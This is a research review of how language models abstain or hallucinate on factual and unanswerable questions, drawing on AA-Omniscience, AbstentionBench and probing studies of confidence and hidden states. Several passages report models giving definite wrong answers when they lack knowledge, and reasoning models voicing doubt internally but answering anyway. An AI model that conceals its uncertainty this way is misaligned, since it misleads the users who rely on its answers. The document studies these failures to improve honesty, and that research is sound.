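When a prompt invites models to abstain on factual questions, the best models of 2026 give far fewer wrong answers than the best of late 2025. It is less clear whether models have improved on unanswerable questions, because the broadest test of such questions covers older models.

### A factual test that invites abstention

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 difficult short-answer questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. The models had no tools or documents. The prompt told them to answer only if they were confident, because abstaining was better than answering wrongly. Another model graded each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted.

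The main score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1. The team also reports a hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly right + abstained).

This is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, not by the total number of answers it gave.

Two Google models with nearly equal accuracy differed widely in how often they answered wrongly. In March 2026, Artificial Analysis, the company that runs the test, listed Gemini 3 Pro Preview at 56% right and the newer Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 55%. Their net scores (right minus wrong) were 16 and 33, so the older model answered about 40% of the questions wrongly and the newer one about 22%. The newer model abstained or gave a partly right answer on 23% of the questions, compared with 4% for the older one.

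Artificial Analysis has since added newer models. In October 2026 it launched *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, which drops questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not directly comparable with earlier ones. Some shares in the table are calculated from the published scores and are accurate only to about a percentage point because of rounding.

| Results | Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Net score |
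|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson and colleagues, November 2025 | Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 22% | 0 |
| Same | GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 |
| Same | Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 |
| Artificial Analysis, April 2026 | GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57% | 37% | 6% | 20 |
| Artificial Analysis, August 2026 | Claude Opus 5 (max) | 61% | 24% | 15% | 37 |
| Same | Claude Fable 5 (max) | 65% | 22% | 13% | 43 |
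| Artificial Analysis, September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 67% | 24% | 9% | 43 |
| Artificial Analysis, version 1.1 | Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 |
| Same | Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 |

The words in brackets are settings for how much the model reasons before it replies. Gemini 4 Carbon has a published net score of 54 and a published hallucination rate of 11%. If c is the percentage of questions it answers correctly, then c − 0.11(100 − c) = 54, which gives c = 58.6.

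The September list also ranked GPT-6 Astra (high) first, with a net score of 44. It was not among the three most accurate entries, so it got at most about 65% right and 21% wrong. By the same reasoning, Claude Opus 5.5 (max), which scored 48 on version 1.1, got at most about 66% right and 18% wrong.

Much of the improvement came from models knowing more. Claude Fable 5.1 abstained less than Claude 4.1 Opus had, but it got nearly twice as many questions right. Gemini 4 Carbon leads Fable 5.1 because it gave far fewer wrong answers, though it also gave fewer right ones. Fable 5.1 scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is below about 0.54, and Gemini 4 Carbon scores higher above that.

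*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a guide to Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, describes another test without tools. On 100Q-Hard, Anthropic's own set of difficult questions, the model got 60.1% right and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong. Like Fable 5.1, when it didn't have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of saying it was unsure.

### Is this better self-knowledge or a higher threshold?

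We can't calculate K or U from the published scores, because they don't show which withheld answers would have been right. A high abstention rate could therefore just reflect a high threshold.

The hallucination rate is particularly easy to misread because a model that always abstains gets a perfect 0%. Gemini 4 Argon (high) has the lowest rate on version 1.1, at 4%, but its net score is not among the top three. So it can't have got more than about 49% of the questions right, and it must have abstained or given a partly right answer on roughly half of them or more. In September, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1%.

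The net score has a similar weakness. In November 2025, a model that never answered would have ranked fourth out of 36.

Still, it is very unlikely that Gemini 4 Carbon abstained at random. About 93% of its full answers were right, so if it had withheld answers at random, it would have got about 93% of all the questions right by answering everything. No model on the list exceeded 68%. If it would have got 68% right, as Fable 5.1 did, K would be 58.6/68, or 86%, and U would be 1 − 4.6/32, also 86% (counting partly right answers as abstentions). If it would have got 75% right, K would be 78% and U 82%. These figures are only illustrations because they depend on assumed accuracies, but they suggest much better discrimination than the prompts achieved with Llama 2.

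Leaked questions probably don't explain these scores. Across 86 models, net scores averaged only 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones. Developers may still have trained their models to respond well to this kind of prompt, and the scores can't show whether the improvement is more general than that.

They also come from a single prompt. No study described here reports running all four prompts on a 2026 frontier model. The tests of GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 covered only parts of the comparison, and the Llama 2 results can't substitute for the missing tests.

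### Questions that no model should answer directly

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. In its introductory example, a vet prescribes a dog 5 mg of a drug per kilogram, and the owner asks how much to give without mentioning the dog's weight, so a model can't work out the dose however much it knows. The unanswerable questions cover unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective matters, missing context and unclear intent. Most datasets also include questions that the model should answer.

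A model counts as abstaining if it says "I don't know", asks for clarification, points out a false premise or adds a suitable caveat. Llama 3.1 8B classified each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time on a sample. The main measure is recall, the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstained.

The 20 models included GPT-4o, o1, Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Llama 3.1. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a small set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions with the patient's details removed. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5 32B had the highest averages, but no model led on every dataset.

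Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a system prompt, an instruction placed before the conversation, that described situations in which the model should not answer directly. It raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models without a significant loss of precision, so the models did not start abstaining indiscriminately. They doubt that such a prompt fixes the underlying weakness in reasoning about uncertainty, but it is an easy improvement for an operator to make.

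None of the studies described here includes a 2026 rerun of the benchmark on frontier models, so their results don't show how well GPT-6 Astra or Gemini 4 would handle these questions.

### The effects of size, reasoning and post-training

On AbstentionBench, average recall barely changed between the versions of Llama 3.1 with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. But when Liang and colleagues told Qwen2.5 models to reply "I don't know" to unanswerable questions, the larger ones gave that reply much more often. *Do LLMs Know When to NOT Answer?* (2024) similarly found that instructions to abstain and worked examples helped stronger models more than smaller ones. Larger models may be better at following a request to abstain without being more likely to abstain unprompted. Training can matter more than size, since Liang and colleagues' 3-billion-parameter Abstain-R1 was competitive with DeepSeek-R1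 on unanswerable questions.

To isolate the effect of reasoning, Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from. One was a Llama 3.3 70B trained on DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning, and the other was s1.1, a similarly trained version of Qwen2.5 32B. Abstention recall was on average 24% lower in the reasoning models, and it fell even on maths and science questions, where such training normally helps. Both models learned by imitating written solutions, so the drop may come from those examples as much as from reasoning itself.

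A second experiment varied only how long s1.1 could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more reasoning, accuracy on answerable questions rose, but abstention recall stayed about the same on one set of maths problems with missing information and fell on another. The model often invented the missing information. Results for o1's reasoning settings were mixed, so longer reasoning doesn't always reduce abstention.

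The reasoning often contained doubts that the final answer left out. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it isn't. This is compatible with the earlier evidence that reasoning improves the calibration of confidence numbers, because a model can express doubt accurately when asked for a number and still give a definite answer to the question.

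On AA-Omniscience, where every question has an answer, a little more reasoning hardly changed the results. Claude Opus 5 got 61% right and 24% wrong at its highest reasoning setting, and 60% right and 25% wrong at the next highest. This compares only two high settings of one model, so it can't show what would happen without reasoning.

AbstentionBench tested the copies of the Tülu 3 models that their developers released after each stage of post-training. The first stage trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate good replies, and the second trained it on pairs of better and worse replies. These two stages raised recall in most scenarios, but the first sharply lowered it on questions with missing context. The last stage, reinforcement learning that rewards verifiably correct results, lowered recall. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that this reward trains models to give definite answers, much as right-or-wrong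 grading rewards guessing.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) show more directly in *From Reweighting to Rewriting* that training examples affect abstention. They used AbstentionBench's categories to study four open models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. For each model, they estimated which training examples most affected abstention, rewrote the replies in 2.5% of the training data, and trained the model again from the same starting point. Replies that declined to answer raised abstention recall on questions with unknown answers, and replies that encouraged answering lowered it. Rewriting the chosen examples had a larger effect than rewriting random ones, while deleting the chosen examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects. Since the main measure was recall, much of the change could come from the models becoming more or less willing to abstain on any question.

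### Likely errors and unanswerable questions need different signals

Suppose someone asks why Auroras Encore fell at the first fence in the 2013 Grand National. The horse won, so the question has no correct direct answer, but a model could easily write a plausible explanation of the fall.

Liang et al. and the AbstentionBench team studied questions like this. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested whether the signals that detect likely errors also detect such questions. He used five models with 2 to 14 billion parameters: Gemma 2 2B, three sizes of Qwen2.5, and Llama 3.1 8B. Each answered 240 or 300 questions from SelfAware, half of them unanswerable. He sorted the results into right answers, wrong answers to answerable questions, and replies to unanswerable questions.

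He then trained simple classifiers on output confidence, taken from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, and on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.

Gemma's average output confidence, on a standardized scale, was 0.77 for right answers, −0.23 for wrong ones and −0.05 for replies to unanswerable questions. A confidence threshold can therefore filter out many wrong answers, but wrong answers and replies to unanswerable questions score almost alike. An answerability score computed from the hidden states averaged 0.90, 0.86 and −0.90 for the same three groups, so it clearly separated unanswerable questions from answerable ones but hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. The other models showed much the same pattern.

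SelfAware makes unanswerable questions look easier to detect than they are. Its answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, and a classifier given only the words of the question had an AUROC of 0.87. Wagner therefore also used CREPE, a set of real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. He took 500 ordinary questions and 500 with a false premise. The table shows the range of AUROCs across the five models.

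| Signal | Right or wrong answer, SelfAware | Answerable or not, SelfAware | Sound or false premise, CREPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence, trained classifier | 0.64–0.84 | 0.54–0.67 | 0.50–0.58 |
| Prior prompt, P(IK) | – | 0.61–0.88 | 0.54–0.66 |
| Posterior prompt, P(True) | – | – | 0.54–0.58 |
| Prompt asking whether the premise is sound | – | – | 0.43–0.67 |
| Words of the question | – | 0.87 | 0.59 |
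| Hidden states, trained classifier | 0.59–0.88 | 0.97–0.99 | 0.69–0.73 |

On CREPE, the models were about as confident in their answers to questions with false premises as in the rest. Asking them directly helped only a little. The best prompt reached an AUROC of 0.67, which would give a balanced score of about 62% at the best threshold if the score distributions for the two kinds of question were equally wide. The hidden states contained more information, but much less than the SelfAware results suggest.

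The hidden states predicted right and wrong answers better in the three larger models (0.80 to 0.88) than in the two smaller ones (0.59 and 0.64), but output confidence did not get better at detecting unanswerable questions as model size increased. Wagner had few right answers to work with, because the models got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right. All five models are also small by current standards, so the pattern may not hold for frontier models.

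Output confidence can help detect some unanswerable questions. Gemma's had an AUROC of 0.90 on questions about invented countries, probably because an unfamiliar name lowered the model's confidence. False premises about familiar things are harder to detect because the model has plenty of related material to draw on.

So a prompt that helps with one problem may do little for the other. When asked "Do you know the answer?", a model can say Yes to the question about the fall, since a plausible explanation is available. Telling a model to look for false premises or missing details won't help with the original Grand National question, because nothing in it is false or missing.

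### Telling a model to check the premise

Wagner tried such an instruction on 120 CREPE questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones. The ordinary prompt asked for an answer, and the second prompt added that the model should point out any false assumption instead of answering. He then used the hidden-state classifier to choose which 35% of the questions got the second prompt. Each cell gives the share of false premises that the model challenged, then the share of sound premises that it challenged.

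| When the instruction was used | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Always | 74%, 57% | 76%, 78% |
| On a random 35% | 26%, 20% | 27%, 27% |
| On the 35% chosen from hidden states | 42%, 14% | 41%, 16% |

With the instruction always on, Llama challenged most false premises but also more than half of the sound ones. In one case it denied that Neosporin is an antibiotic. Qwen challenged sound premises slightly more often than false ones. The instruction made both models much more likely to object but gave them little or no ability to tell false premises from sound ones.

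The objections were more selective when a classifier used the model's hidden states to choose which questions got the instruction. Wagner says this roughly tripled the precision of Llama's challenges, but his figures show a smaller gain. With equal numbers of sound and false premises, 56% of Llama's challenges were justified when every question got the instruction, and 75% when the classifier chose. Many more false premises also went unchallenged with the classifier.

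A model can be right to challenge a question's premise and still give a wrong correction. Wagner used a separate model to compare the replies with CREPE's reference corrections. With the instruction always on, Llama gave a challenge that passed this check on only 47% of the false-premise questions. Some of its other replies may have been correct but worded differently from the reference.

He also tested a rule under which the model answers only when the answerability score and output confidence pass separate thresholds. For Llama on SelfAware, he aimed for the model to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and give at most half of the wrong answers. The rule met both limits and kept 12 of 16 right answers in the final test, compared with 5 for a threshold on confidence alone. A classifier that combined both signals into one score kept 13. With so few right answers, these results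 support using both signals but can't show which way of combining them is better.
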